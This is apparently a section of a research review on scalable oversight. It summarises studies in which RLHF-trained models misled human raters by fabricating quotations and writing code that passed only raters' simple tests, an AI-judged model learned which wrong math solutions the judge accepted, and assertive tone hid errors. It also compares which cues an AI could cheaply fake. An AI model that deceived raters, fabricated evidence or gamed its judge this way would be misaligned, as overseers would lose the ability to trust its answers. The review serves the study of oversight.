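In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have advisers work together instead of competing. The advisers start with different answers, look for the exact point on which they disagree, and may change sides. On expert-level questions, AI judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debate. The advisers often resolve the disagreement themselves, so the result depends heavily on their ability and honesty. Jiang and colleagues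 say that a dishonest model would undermine either format. They assume that the advisers are generally trying to find the truth, which is hard to accept for a model that was rewarded in training for winning approval.

### What happens when a model learns from the ratings

In most experiments so far, the AI system stayed the same while researchers changed the display. Training on ratings also changes the system. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after such training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

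The researchers trained two small open models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. For the reading task, the reward came from a model trained to imitate human judgements, either of arguments about similar stories or of chatbot answers in general. For programming, a pilot study had found that people tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

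| Task and reward | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded for convincing arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, rewarded for general appeal | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, rewarded for passing simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were correct. Raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's output, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on its programs.

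Raters' comments showed what had misled them. The trained reading model had become better at inventing evidence. In one answer it fabricated a quotation full of economic figures, and a rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote less readable, tangled code and avoided the mistakes people look for first. In one case its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set.

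### A flaw in the training experiment

The paper presents its training as a standard procedure, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran part of it and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The paper's code cut each story so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the story. Under these conditions, a model cannot learn to answer correctly and the reward model cannot tell whether an answer is correct, so the model can only learn to sound right. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

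Chandna and colleagues then gave the story to both the model and the judge, switched to a newer model that could read the full text, and made some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the version rewarded for general appeal. When they withheld the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near 50%, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They found that the code truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

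The original authors replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters with little time cannot check long sources. But their paper had not mentioned the missing information, which changes what the result means. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, and nobody has shown that those ratings were wrong. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment is evidence about a model that cannot find the answer and learns from a judge that cannot check it. It is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, and the increases in the table probably exaggerate any such effect.

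Non-expert raters of technical claims are in much the same position as a judge that cannot check, so such a judge is a realistic worry. The rerun gives some reason to think that letting the judge see the evidence changes what a model learns. However, the researchers restored the story to both the model and the judge, so they could not separate the effect of the judge seeing it from the effect of the model seeing it.

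### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, isolated tone as one way an answer can win approval. They told several language models to respond either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked online workers who hadn't seen that instruction to mark errors in the responses. For comparison, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

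Workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Tone also led them to judge that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers counted fewer errors in the cautious answers, partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

A separate group of workers rated overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded. Earlier in the same study, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did. Training on such ratings would reward a firm tone more reliably than accuracy. Llama 2, trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models with equal quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

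### A newer training experiment with an AI judge

More recent work on current models mostly uses AI judges instead of human ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite deciding which solutions to reward. (RLAIF replaces the human feedback in RLHF with AI feedback.) As training went on, the judge approved more of the model's solutions, but fewer of them were correct, because the model had learned which wrong solutions the judge would accept, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

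Adding a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong largely prevented the decline. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than raising the peak, because a developer who trains on claims with unknown answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

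In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer and longer until it won almost every time, right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining itself fully. Length also influences human readers to some extent. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate.

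### Cues that are cheap or costly to fake

A cue loses its value once false claims carry it as often as true ones, as the earlier example of the confidence mark showed. How quickly that happens should depend on who produces the cue. A model can use a firmer tone, write more, add citations or state higher confidence just by changing its text, whether or not the claim is true. A verified quotation, a rerun analysis or an independent record of the model's calibration has to come from a person or program outside the model.

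| Cue | What it takes to attach it to a false claim | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | Firmer wording | Workers missed more factual errors (Hosking and colleagues) |
| Length | More text | An AI critic won by writing more (Kenton and colleagues) |
| Number of citations | More links | Links raised trust in a wrong answer (Li and Aral) |
| Stated confidence | A higher number | No training experiment described here |
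| Verified quotation | A real passage that seems to fit | Persuasive consultants still misled AI judges (Khan and colleagues) |
| Rerun analysis | An error that survives the rerun | No training experiment described here |
| Independently measured calibration | Good results on the claims checked and worse ones elsewhere | No training experiment described here |

The division between cues that are easy to fake and cues that are hard to fake is an inference, because none of these experiments trained a model on ratings from people who were shown verified quotes, results of rerun analyses or calibration measurements, and then tested whether those cues still separated true claims from false ones.

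The existing results also suggest that some evidence is harder to fake than other evidence. A system can't invent a verified quote if the software works, but it can easily select a misleading one. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the programs passed tests that raters had written and run themselves, so an outside check can fail when it is short and predictable. A rerun on fresh data is harder to anticipate, but it loses value if the system can keep submitting claims until one passes, so the rater needs to know how many it submitted.

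Measured calibration has a similar weakness. If a developer shows raters how often past claims with the same rating proved true, the system cannot alter that figure by printing a higher number. But the figure applies only to claims like those the developer checked, which will often be the easiest to check.
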